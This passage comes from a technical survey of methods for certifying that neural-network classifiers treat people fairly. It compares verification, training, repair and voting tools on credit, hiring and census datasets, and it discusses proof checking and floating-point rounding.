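Exact backward analysis is slow because it has to follow both branches of every unsettled neuron, meaning one that could be on or off. Libra therefore starts with a faster forward pass that uses intervals. The user sets the maximum number of unsettled neurons in a region and the minimum width of an attribute's range. If the forward pass shows that a region can produce only one label, the region is fair and needs no further analysis. If a region could produce more than one label but is within the neuron limit, Libra keeps it for the backward analysis. Otherwise, Libra cuts the region along an unprotected attribute, or sets it aside if the pieces would be too narrow.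 The backward analysis can then run on the kept regions in parallel.

Urban and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with four hidden neurons, with the amount requested and the applicant's age both scaled from 0 to 1. They allow two unsettled neurons and a minimum width of 0.25. Libra sets aside amounts above 0.75 and analyses the other 75% of the domain. It finds bias for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75 and none below 0.54, so 54% of the domain is fair, 21% is biased, and the remaining 25% is unexamined. Allowing more unsettled neurons or narrower pieces would reduce the unexamined part but take more computing time.

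This precision limits Libra to small networks. Mazzucato and Urban extended the tool in 2021, but Kim and colleagues, who discuss both versions, say that analyzing a network with 20 hidden neurons takes several hours even on multiple processors.

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines region splitting with a constraint solver. It builds a dual network and uses the solver Marabou to search for a bias instance in the whole domain. If Marabou finds one or the result is inconclusive, DeepGemini cuts the domain in two and repeats the search on each half. It reports the share of the domain that Marabou proves fair as a fairness score. Because the solver compares actual pairs of inputs, it can certify a region that contains an ordinary decision boundary.

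DeepGemini and Libra were each given 30 minutes per network on a set of COMPAS networks with five hidden layers. DeepGemini certified an average of 51% of the domain. Xie and colleagues report an average of 27% for Libra, but the values printed on their chart average 14%. On the largest networks, with 250 neurons, DeepGemini averaged 50% with its better setting, while Libra certified nothing because its forward pass used up the 30 minutes.

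Xie and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which attribute DeepGemini should split on. Two pick the most influential attribute, each in a different way, and the third picks one at random. No rule was best throughout, and they recommend trying the random one first. So it is unclear how much of FairQuant's speed comes from its gradient rule and how much from its fast bounds.

DeepGemini can also check targeted queries, such as whether race affects predictions for women under 25. Of 60 networks trained on deliberately biased data, 54 had a bias instance in the queried group, as did 17 of 60 trained on versions of the data without that bias.

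### From a share of the domain to a share of applicants

FairQuant, Libra and DeepGemini are global, meaning they analyze every input in a region, whether or not any real person resembles it. By default, they also weight every part of the domain equally, so a certified share of 90% can cover far fewer than 90% of applicants if most applicants fall in the other 10%.

The toy network shows how large the difference can be. Take the certificate for interview scores of 3 and above, and suppose two employers use the network. In both applicant pools, each number of years' experience is equally common at every score, but the scores themselves differ:

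| Interview score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Covered by the certificate | Actually treated equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| First employer | 5% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 92% |
| Second employer | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 63% |

Each row uses the same network and proof but a different weighting. Xie and colleagues suggest that banks could require a fairness score above 95% for credit models. Such a rule would need to specify the weighting, since a model could score above 95% when weighted by volume and still treat many of a bank's customers unequally.

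Kim et al. and Urban et al. both say their methods can use a realistic distribution instead of a uniform one. Reweighting doesn't affect the proofs for individual regions, but it makes the total an estimate, because nobody knows the exact distribution of future applicants. The weights also need to reflect correlations between attributes, because multiplying the share of 20-year-olds by the share of widowed people would greatly overstate the share who are both.

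A simple way to account for such correlations is to count how many real records fall in certified regions. If 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants do, about 95% of applicants are covered, with a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. This estimate holds only while future applicants resemble past ones. If the bank moves into a new market, it has to count again, but it can reuse the regional proofs.

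### Limits on how far a score can change

Benussi and colleagues' method is also global, but it gives a bound on how far the predicted probabilities for any two similar people can differ, rather than a share of the domain. Their experiments covered networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons each, and the solver had a time limit of 180 seconds. The training data excluded the protected attributes.

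The bounds grew as the definition of "similar" became looser. Once people could differ by 0.25 under the similarity metric, the bound exceeded 0.5 for every network. Because the bound is only an upper limit, this shows that the method couldn't certify these networks at that threshold. Benussi and colleagues take it to mean that similar people would get different labels. Two people whose probabilities differed by more than 0.5 would be on opposite sides of the usual cutoff, but the bound doesn't prove that such a pair exists.

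Even an actual pair would be hard to interpret. These networks don't receive the protected attributes, so any difference in output comes from other attributes. The difference could reflect a proxy for sex or race, which a learned metric is meant to detect. As with relaxed queries, it could also reflect relevant attributes such as education.

Networks with more layers tended to have smaller bounds, whereas robustness research generally finds larger networks more fragile. Benussi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may depend less on the exact value of any one attribute. Loose bounds are unlikely to explain the result, because they would make deeper networks look worse.

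### Guarantees for populations near the data

Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, object that proving global guarantees takes effort on people who don't exist. Their example is a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small-business loan. They propose a guarantee for the people in a dataset and for populations that resemble them.

The method takes one person, encloses everyone who counts as similar to them in a box, and uses interval bounds to calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output over the box. The output can't vary among these people by more than the difference between the two limits. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so an organisation could do it each time the network makes a decision.

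The method then averages these limits over a sample of people. To cover other populations, it allows everyone's attributes to change, as long as the average change stays within a budget. One person may change a lot if others change little. The populations within this budget form a Wasserstein ball. The certificate is an upper limit on the average variation for any population in the ball.

This is a much weaker guarantee than a no-bias certificate, because it concerns an average. An average variation of 0.05 could mean that every person's output can vary by 0.05, or that 5% of people have outputs that can vary by the maximum of 1 while everyone else's are fixed. An average doesn't identify who is affected, and it doesn't limit how many labels can change, since even a small variation can change the label of someone near the cutoff.

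Wicker and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 256 neurons on US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. For an income-prediction network trained without gender, the certified limit was 1.000, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Training the network to lower this limit reduced it to 0.042, but accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. On tasks that predict employment and health insurance coverage, the same training reduced the limits from about 1 to 0.067 and 0.071, respectively.

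Each of these figures comes from a sample of 1,000 people, so it has sampling error. Wicker and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.043 at 95% confidence, which is as large as the income network's certified limit. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require a sample of more than 18,000 people.

They also tested whether the budget is realistic. They trained networks on data from California and used the differences between US states to choose how far the population could change. Their upper limits were somewhat loose but covered the variation measured when they applied the networks to other states. This result supports using the method for a planned expansion, provided the new population doesn't differ by more than the budget allows.

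The method can handle larger networks than Benussi and colleagues' method could. Wicker and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 neurons in less than an hour on a laptop. But their certified limits increased with network size, which they attribute to looser interval bounds, not necessarily to less fair networks.

### Certificates for one person at a time

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) certifies fairness for individual people without trying to cover the population between them. It picks 100 people at random from a dataset, flips each person's protected attribute and checks whether the label stays the same. For relaxed queries, it also lets numerical attributes vary by up to ε and uses star sets to compute exactly which outputs the network could then produce. A star set describes a region by a central point, a list of directions and linear limits on how far the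 region extends in each direction. Each neuron that could be on or off can split a star set in two.

The tool's Verified Fairness score is the share of the 100 sampled people who pass. One advantage is that the sample reflects the people in the dataset, so common kinds of applicant count for more than rare ones. But each certificate covers only one person, or that person's close neighbours in a relaxed query, and with a sample this small, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points. When a query only flips a two-valued attribute, running the network twice would give the same answer as verification.

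Tumlin and colleagues tested nine of the networks that Biswas and Rajan had used for Fairify. For plain flips of sex, or of age in Bank Marketing, the scores were:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the three networks | Verified Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.5–84.8% | 87–89% |
| German Credit | 74.0–76.0% | 74–77% |
| Bank Marketing | 88.7–89.0% | 84–89% |

The scores are suspiciously close to the accuracies. By their definition, they would mean that about a quarter of German Credit applicants would get a different decision if their sex were changed. The software may instead compare the new prediction with the recorded outcome, as robustness tools often do. It would then count every wrongly classified person as treated unfairly, even if changing their sex made no difference to the decision.

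In 2026, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, in *NNV3*, reported new results from FairNNV as part of a larger verification toolkit. They used two Adult networks, a small one with 24 hidden neurons and a medium one with 50. The scores for different values of ε were:

| Network | Flip only | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89% | 87% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 22% |
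| Medium | 87% | 86% | 82% | 71% | 50% | 27% |

From the first column to the last, the time rose from 0.78 to 5.5 seconds for the small network and from 0.72 to 99 seconds for the medium one. *NNV3* gives these as times per person, but the 2024 paper reported similar times for all 100 people together, so *NNV3*'s figures are probably totals too.

The steep fall in the scores is weak evidence of bias, because people also fail a relaxed query when their label depends on age or working hours alone. Only the plain-flip column isolates the protected attribute.

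The same caution applies to the most striking result in the 2024 paper. Tumlin and colleagues retrained three Adult networks with adversarial debiasing, which penalises a network if a second network can guess a person's sex from the first one's output. All three networks improved on group measures of fairness but generally scored lower on relaxed queries than before. They conclude that the retrained networks are more prone to unfairness, but retraining may only have moved more people close to the cutoff. Changing only the recorded sex of the people who failed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

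## Changing a model so that it can be certified

Ordinary training rarely produces a classifier without bias instances. One easy way to get such a classifier is to give everyone the same label, so that no pair of people can get different ones. This constant classifier is fair but nearly useless. On Adult, predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 is right about 76% of the time, compared with about 85% for a typical neural network.

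The other easy way is to leave the protected attribute out of the inputs. Two people who differ only in sex then have identical inputs, so the classifier must give them the same label. This proof needs no solver and works for a network of any size.

Removing the protected attribute is also the baseline for judging every other method. Suppose a classifier f has a no-bias certificate for a domain in which every combination of attribute values is valid. Its label doesn't depend on the protected value s, so f(x, s) = f(x, s₀) for any fixed value s₀. A classifier that never receives s can therefore give the same labels by always using s₀, so f can't be more accurate than the best classifier without the protected attribute. A more elaborate method is worthwhile only if it finds a better classifier than removal does, works where nobody can retrain the model, or meets a stricter condition, such as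 the one a relaxed query checks.

### Removing an attribute and masking it

Masking, which zeroes the protected attribute in the training data but leaves the input in place, is weaker than removal. In a neural network, each training step changes an input's weights in proportion to the input's value, so the weights on a column of zeros get no updates from the data and may keep their random starting values. If the software later supplies the applicant's actual sex, those weights affect the output. The masked RBF models that stayed biased in John and colleagues' experiments had a related problem.

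Masking is safe if the software also supplies the same fixed value at prediction time, which amounts to removing the attribute. The choice of value still affects who is accepted. The toy hiring network accepts 28 of the 30 combinations of interview score and experience if it treats everyone as a woman, and 22 if it treats everyone as a man. Both versions have a no-bias certificate.

### Training with a fairness penalty

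LCIFR, which Ruoss and colleagues published in 2020, trains a model in two parts. An encoder turns each person into a list of numbers and is trained to place similar people close together. A classifier then labels these lists and is trained to be robust, so that small changes to a list don't change the label. To certify one person, a verifier checks that everyone in the neighbourhood around that person's list gets the same label. Khedr and Shoukry point out that this guarantee is local, covering only people similar to the one checked.

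Zhang and Sun compared LCIFR with ordinary training by flipping protected attributes in test records. With LCIFR, no flip changed a label on Adult, German Credit or COMPAS. On law school records, flipping gender still changed the label for 49% of people. Accuracy on Adult hardly fell, but on COMPAS it dropped from 72.5% to 66.4%. LCIFR took 497 seconds to train on Adult, about four times as long as ordinary training.

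CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry's system, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × fairness penalty.

The penalty is an upper limit on how much the network's outputs can differ for two similar people. It is computed from bounds on two joined copies of the network. Because it depends on the weights and the input domain, not on the training records, it also discourages bias in parts of the domain that have no training records.

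Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is fair if this limit reaches zero. But their formula for the limit omits the condition that the two people be similar, so as printed it covers any two people, including the most and least qualified. A limit of zero would then require the network to give everyone the same output. In practice, the penalty only makes bias less likely, and the certificates come from running CertiFair's verifier after training.

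Their results on German Credit show what happens as λ grows. The certified figure is the share of regions that passed a relaxed query:

| λ | Accuracy | Regions certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.0005 | 74.3% | 14.8% |
| 0.005 | 72.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.007 | 72.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.01 | 73.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 100% |

Most of the gain costs little accuracy, but the network that passed everywhere is less accurate than approving everyone.

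Khedr and Shoukry also recorded how often each network gave the positive label, to check that the networks weren't becoming trivial. On Adult, the share of people given that label fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%. On law school records, it fell from 21.5% to 9.1% for the network trained for the relaxed query, so some of that network's improvement may come from rejecting more people.

They also tested a local penalty, which considers only the neighbourhoods of training records. For plain attribute flips on law school records, they certified 86% of regions with the local penalty, against 70% with the global one, and the model was more accurate. On German Credit, the local penalty was worse on both measures. Training took less than 20 minutes in the slowest case, which Khedr and Shoukry contrast with the nine hours that Benussi and colleagues' method needed for a single layer of 100 neurons.

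### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Zhang and Sun's correct-by-construction training is meant to make verification of the finished network unnecessary. It has two stages:

1. Give the network tiny random weights and use Fairify to prove that it is fair. This is easy because the network has learned nothing yet. All six starting networks passed, in between 2 and 38 minutes.
2. Train the network, but randomise the protected attribute at every step. The program keeps a person's true value with some probability q and otherwise substitutes another value. This is called randomised response, after a survey technique that lets people answer sensitive questions without revealing the truth.

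Zhang and Sun choose q so that the updates favour no protected group on average. They conclude that a network that starts fair is guaranteed to stay fair.

A linear model shows how much the randomisation achieves. Let the score be w·x + a·p, where p is −1 or 1 and its weight a starts at zero. With ordinary training, a person whose prediction is off by e pushes a by an amount proportional to e·p. With randomised response, the average push is proportional to

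(2q − 1)·e·p.

At q = 0.75, the model still starts to learn the effect of p, but at half the usual speed. The average push is zero for everyone only at q = 0.5, when the recorded value is a coin toss. The method then keeps the model from using the protected attribute by destroying its information, just as removing the attribute would.

The coin toss also leaves some noise, because the pushes cancel on average but not exactly in any finite run. The weight a therefore usually ends up slightly above or below zero. With continuous attributes, as shown earlier, even a tiny weight creates a bias instance unless everyone gets the same label. In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun claim only that the updated network is "expected" to be fair. They show that larger samples make big deviations unlikely, but even small deviations rule out a no-bias certificate.

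The proof also assumes that the starting network gives both people in a pair exactly the same output, whereas Fairify checks only that their labels match. It treats each training step as if the network were linear, which is only approximately true, and the errors can add up over thousands of steps.

The experiments suggest that the finished networks make little use of the protected attribute. In nine combinations of dataset and attribute, Zhang and Sun flipped the attribute for every person in the test data, and no label changed. But they didn't run a verifier on any finished network. The German Credit test set has 200 people, so finding no changed labels among them rules out, at 95% confidence, only bias that affects more than about 1.5% of such applicants.

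Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and training took only 2% longer than usual. The most striking result was on the law school data, where flipping gender changed the ordinary network's label for 74% of test records, yet the new network was only 0.01 points less accurate. Gender evidently added almost nothing to accuracy there, so a network trained without it should do about as well, though Zhang and Sun don't report one. Such a network would have a real certificate, and so would theirs if they set the weights on the protected input to zero after training.

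### Repairing a network after training

A bank that has bought a network may lack the data to train a new one. Repair methods instead adjust the existing weights. Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (2025), present a tool called FaVeR that alternates between searching for bias and correcting it:

1. A solver searches the on/off combinations for a bias instance. If it rules out every combination, the network is certified.
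2. If the search finds a bias instance, FaVeR compares each neuron's value for the two people. It selects the neurons whose values differ by at least the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences.
3. It adjusts the weights of those neurons, starting with the last layer, and undoes any change that costs too much accuracy. Then it searches again.

If the loop ends with a search that finds no bias instance, the certificate covers the whole input domain. If it ends because it reached its iteration limit or the model lost accuracy, there is no certificate. Fayyazi and colleagues report that FaVeR repaired every network they tested, with an accuracy loss of less than 2.27%.

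Two of the printed formulas don't match the text. The search condition requires at least one protected attribute to be equal in the two people, but it should require at least one to differ. If sex were the only protected attribute, no pair would qualify and every network would pass. The text states the condition correctly, and the software presumably follows it.

The other formula, the rule for changing weights, lowers positive weights towards zero but makes negative weights more negative, which can increase bias. In the toy network's bias instance at an interview score of 1 and three years' experience, the man's output is 0.6 below the woman's. The output neuron qualifies for adjustment. If the rule changes its weights by 10%, they go from 0.2 and −1 to 0.18 and −1.1, and the gap grows to 0.68. Shrinking both weights by 10% would have reduced it to 0.54. According to Fayyazi and colleagues'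 theorem, a small enough update always reduces the gap, so either the formula or the theorem needs correcting. A certificate from the final search wouldn't depend on either, since it concerns the repaired network and not how it was repaired.

### Guarantees for listed people

ProF, the tool described in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a weaker guarantee. It ensures fair treatment only for 100 people taken from the training data and everyone similar to them, under either a plain attribute flip or a relaxed query.

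ProF computes bounds on the last hidden layer for each of 100 people's neighbourhoods. It retrains the network to narrow these bounds, using up to 500 training records to preserve accuracy. A mixed-integer solver then looks for the smallest change to the final layer's weights that puts all outputs within each neighbourhood on the same side of zero. If the solver finds one, the bounds prove that all the neighbourhoods are fair, even for a relaxed query, where a neighbourhood can contain infinitely many inputs.

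The toy network can illustrate the solver's step. Suppose the list contains only the woman and the man with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience. The output is 0.2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are 5.6 and 1.0 for the woman, and 6.1 and 1.7 for the man. Giving both the job would require raising the weight of 0.2 to about 0.279, while rejecting both requires lowering it to just under 0.179. The solver makes the smaller change regardless of which original decision was right, so the woman loses the job.

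This repair also creates a new bias instance. Among applicants with a score of 2 and three years' experience, the man's output falls from 0.12 to −0.05, so he is rejected while the woman still gets the job. The network has six bias instances both before and after the repair. A guarantee for listed people can therefore hold exactly without reducing the total number of bias instances. FaVeR's final search would have found the new pair.

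The same example shows why ProF uses symbolic bounds. Plain intervals would allow one person to have the man's h₁ and the woman's h₂. To reject that impossible applicant as well, the solver would have to lower the weight further, to about 0.164.

ProF's actual repairs cover 100 people and adjust the earlier layers too, and they generalise much better than this one. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the results were:

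| Inputs checked | Biased before repair | Biased after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 listed people | 9.22% | 0% |
| The whole dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% |

Only the zero in the first row is guaranteed. The repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. A simple alternative, which retrains the network on copies of people's records with their protected attributes flipped, took about a second and lowered accuracy by 1.81 points, but it left 4.13% of the dataset biased.

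The repaired German Credit networks showed no bias in any of the three samples, but their accuracy was 69.67%, about the same as approving everyone, so they may now give almost every applicant the same decision. On Adult and Bank Marketing, four testing tools found bias instances in every repaired network they were run on, except that one test of an Adult network measured zero bias to two decimal places.

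### Taking a vote at prediction time

*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) changes how the software uses the network, not the network itself. For each applicant, the method runs the network on every combination of protected values, keeping the other attributes fixed, and returns the most frequent label. Applicants who differ only in protected attributes produce the same set of labels, so they get the same answer. This guarantee holds for all inputs and any network, however biased.

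Mohammadi and colleagues' definition and their printed algorithm treat tied votes differently. In the toy network, the vote is tied 1–1 for applicants with a score of 1 and three years' experience, because the network accepts the woman and rejects the man. By the definition, a tie produces the positive label, so both get the job. The algorithm reverses an applicant's label if at least half the group would get the opposite one, so it rejects the woman and accepts the man. The pair is still a bias instance, now in the man's favour.

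The definition avoids this problem, but when there are only two protected values, the majority vote never settles a disputed case. Every bias instance is a tie, so the rule for ties decides the outcome. Under the published definition, the toy employer would accept an applicant whenever the network would accept either a man or a woman with the same record. A rule that rejected ties would be equally fair by the attribute-flip test, so someone has to choose between the two rules on other grounds.

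With more protected values there is a real majority, but the network's predictions for very rare combinations of those values can outnumber its predictions for common ones, because each combination gets one vote however few people it describes. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the vote on IPUMS Adult, a newer version of Adult, with age, marital status, race, country of origin and sex all protected, which gives 212,380 combinations. The vote changed 24% of the original predictions, and accuracy fell from 81.6% to 73.2%.

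Retraining the network before taking the vote recovered much of this loss. For a sample of training records, a solver finds the protected values that change the network's output most and also change the predicted label. The program adds the altered record to the training data with the original record's correct label. Retraining doesn't guarantee fairness by itself, but it leaves fewer disputed cases to settle by vote. On IPUMS Adult, it also cut prediction time by more than 90%.

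Mohammadi and colleagues compared the accuracy of several approaches:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attributes removed | LCIFR | Vote only | Retraining and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 76.7% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| IPUMS Adult | 81.6% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 79.5% |
| Law school records | 82.7% | 74.2% | 74.1% | 74.4% | 84.1% |

The comparison is probably unfair to removing the protected attributes, which looks like a poor choice on these figures. The other FETA networks had up to 500 passes through the full training data before 50 more passes of retraining. The networks without protected attributes had only the equivalent of the retraining stage, which used 1% of the data for IPUMS Adult and 2% for law school records. On the law school task, they were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common label, which is right 73% of the time.

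The last column also shows that removing the protected attributes could give higher accuracy. Once the vote is in place, the protected attributes no longer affect anyone's label, so the classifier that reaches 84.1% accuracy on law school records depends only on unprotected attributes.

Voting is also slow. On IPUMS Adult, trying every combination of protected values took 71.5 seconds per person, and a solver that stops once it has determined the majority took 9.2 seconds. The network has only three layers of 16 neurons, so evaluating the combinations in large batches would probably be much faster than either. If speed matters, the software owner could instead use one fixed set of protected values for everybody, which gives the same guarantee with a single run of the network.

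### Networks built from logic gates

Another approach is to choose a kind of model that solvers can handle easily, such as the logic gate networks of Kresse and colleagues. Each unit is one of 16 possible gates, such as "both inputs are true" or "exactly one is true". The connections are random and fixed, and training determines which gate each unit uses. Each unit starts as a weighted blend of all 16 gates so that this training is possible, and the finished network keeps only one gate per unit.

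Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class with the most true outputs. The finished network is a logical formula, so a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, can search two copies of it for a bias instance. The solver doesn't have to approximate curves or bound sums. If it proves that no bias instance exists, the certificate covers every input.

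This design makes bias easier to check for but does not remove it. The smallest German Credit network, with three layers of 50 gates, was fair with respect to age at every confidence level, which amounts to a no-bias certificate. For sex and ethnicity, Kresse and colleagues mostly found networks that were fair only above some confidence threshold.

Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks on the same tasks, at about 83% for the larger Adult models. In two examples, including a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer, the solver answered every query within ten seconds. But most German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer exceeded the eight-hour limit. Enlarging the output layer slowed the solver much more than enlarging the earlier layers, but it also improved accuracy more.

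## Whether the proof holds for the software that runs

A no-bias certificate is a proof about a mathematical function, and it may not hold for the program that a bank or an employer runs. That program rounds numbers, prepares inputs in its own way and may change after the proof is made. The proof may also be wrong, because a verifier is a large program that can have bugs, so outsiders need a way to check the proof.

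### What a checkable proof contains

Anyone can check a bias instance by running the model twice, but checking a "no bias" answer requires a record of why every case of bias is impossible.

The toy hiring network has a certificate for interview scores of 3 and above. If a pair in this domain got different labels, the network would have to reject one of the two people, so it is enough to prove that it rejects nobody. Take a man whose h₂ is on. His output is 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ − 0.6, and the network rejects him only if three inequalities hold together:

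- −x₁ ≤ −3
- x₃ ≤ 5
- 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ ≤ 0.6

When the three inequalities are multiplied by 0.6, 0.16 and 1 and added, the left sides cancel and the right sides add up to −1.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.4. The result is 0 ≤ −0.4, which is impossible. The three multipliers are the whole proof for this case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution.

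Finding the multipliers can take a solver a lot of work, but checking them is easy. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the three tests: no multiplier is negative, the left sides cancel, and the right sides add up to less than zero. Since h₁ is always on, the full certificate needs only four cases:

| Case | The network rejects only if | Multipliers | Sum |
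|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, h₂ on | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ ≤ 0 | 0.6, 0.16, 1 | 0 ≤ −1.0 |
| Woman, h₂ off | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ ≤ 0 | 0.4, 0.24, 1 | 0 ≤ −1.2 |
| Man, h₂ on | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ ≤ 0.6 | 0.6, 0.16, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.4 |
| Man, h₂ off | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ ≤ −0.1 | 0.4, 0.24, 1 | 0 ≤ −1.3 |

(When h₂ is off, the second multiplier applies to x₃ ≥ 0 instead of x₃ ≤ 5.)

The same multipliers also prove lower bounds. Those in the third row show that the output is at least 0.4 for any man whose h₂ is on.

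For a verifier that works with regions, such as FairQuant, the natural proof would be a list of regions with bounds on each group's output. A checker would have to confirm that the regions cover the domain and that each one contains every protected value. The second check would detect an error such as putting women in one region and men in another. The checker could confirm the bounds by repeating the interval calculation, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

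### Proofs from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added Farkas-style proofs to Marabou, the solver that DeepGemini uses. As Marabou searches, it records its case splits in a tree. Where a branch ends in a contradiction, it stores the multipliers that prove it. It also stores lemmas, such as a tighter limit on one neuron, with the rule that justifies each. A separate checker then goes through the tree without doing any search of its own. It confirms that the two cases at each split cover both states of a neuron and that each contradiction holds.

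They tested this on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, using 113 queries for which Marabou had returned "no violation". Of the more than 1.46 million dead ends in the proofs, 77 failed the check, affecting 16 queries. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then showed that all 77 cases were impossible, so Marabou's answers were right despite the errors in its proofs. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing of the query, so the checker would miss a mistake there.

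The original checker used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement called Imarabou in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that multipliers which pass its test rule out a solution. They left a proof of the entire checker for future work. On proofs about a robot-navigation network, Imarabou took 106 seconds on average, about 2,000 times as long as the original checker's 0.05 seconds.

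Proofs can also be very large, because their size depends on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

No fairness verifier seems to produce proofs that an independent program can check yet. FairQuant reports percentages, and PyFair reports that no unexplored paths remain. Tools built on Marabou come closest, but according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the solver can produce proofs with only some of its features. Logic gate networks may be an easier place to start, because SAT solvers have long been able to produce such proofs.

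A proof checker can't detect that a query encodes the wrong property. For example, the formula printed in CertiFair rules out every pair that differs only in the protected attribute, so a checker would correctly accept a proof that there are no violations among such pairs. Someone still has to read the query, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Rounding can create or remove a bias instance

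One of the toy network's six bias instances depends on an output of exactly zero. For a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience, h₁ = 2.5 and h₂ = 0.5, so the output is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0. The network accepts only applicants with outputs above zero, so it rejects him, but it accepts the matching woman.

A computer may get a different answer. Double precision, a common number format, keeps about 16 significant digits in binary, and 0.2 and 0.7 have no exact binary form. If a program evaluates the formulas in the order in which they are written, this happens:

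1. The stored 0.2 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ too large, and the stored 0.7 is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ too small.
2. The sum −0.2 + 0.7 therefore comes out as 0.5 − 2⁻⁵⁴, which is the value of h₂.
3. The product 0.2 × 2.5 is slightly above 0.5 and rounds to exactly 0.5.
4. The output is 0.5 − (0.5 − 2⁻⁵⁴) = 2⁻⁵⁴, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

This is more than zero, so the man gets the job and the bias instance disappears. The program has five bias instances, while the network on paper has six.

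Single precision keeps only about seven digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that it is typically the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries. In this format −0.2 + 0.7 falls exactly halfway between two storable numbers and rounds up to 0.5. The output is then 0, and the bias instance returns. The man's result depends on how the computer does the arithmetic:

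| Calculation | Man's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with the printed weights | 0 | reject |
| Double precision | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | hire |
| Single precision | 0 | reject |
| Single precision, multiplying and subtracting in one step | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | hire |
| Exact, with the weights stored in single precision | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | hire |

The fourth row applies to processors that can calculate 0.2h₁ − h₂ with a single rounding at the end. Two machines with the same weights and number format can therefore give different results for this man.

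The last row shows how a correct proof can give a false certificate. Suppose the domain contains only applicants with no experience, and a verifier reads the single-precision weights and calculates without rounding. It finds that every output is positive, so everyone gets the job and there is no bias instance. But the employer's single-precision program rejects the man with a score of 1.

A verifier could avoid this by requiring each output to clear the cutoff by a set margin and reporting anything closer as undecided. For scores of 3 and above, every output is at least 0.4, while single-precision rounding in a network this small shifts the output by a few millionths at most. The certificate for these scores holds in every row of the table.

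A certified region has no margin if it contains a decision boundary and the attributes vary continuously, because some applicants are arbitrarily close to the cutoff. The certificate then holds only if rounding affects both members of each pair in the same way. Removing the protected attribute achieves this, since the program does identical arithmetic for both people. Even then, hardware that adds numbers in a varying order could give the same person different answers on different runs.

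### Research on floating-point soundness

Most research on this problem concerns robustness, not fairness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds that are correct for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. Huang and colleagues similarly caution that PyFair's verdicts apply to the classifier as they encoded it, not to every detail of its floating-point behaviour.

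Rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks, according to tests in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray ran a certifier that computes exactly on three image classifiers and looked for pairs of nearby images that broke its certificates. In single precision, such pairs existed only when the certificate covered changes to the image of about two millionths or less. For changes of the usual size, Murray found no false certificate for any test image. But someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger with little effect on accuracy, and Murray found false certificates for ordinary images in networks altered this way. This matters for fairness certificates too, because the company that supplies the weights may also want the certificate.

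Murray also built a certifier that allows for rounding. It calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. The stricter test only slightly reduced the share of inputs it could certify on five of six models, but on the sixth, that share fell by 27 percentage points. Murray lists Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so the fairness tools built on them also fail to account for rounding.

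Another approach is to verify the program's code instead of the formula. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, from single neuron functions to complete networks. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. For now, a margin is a more practical safeguard than code verification.

### Preparing the inputs

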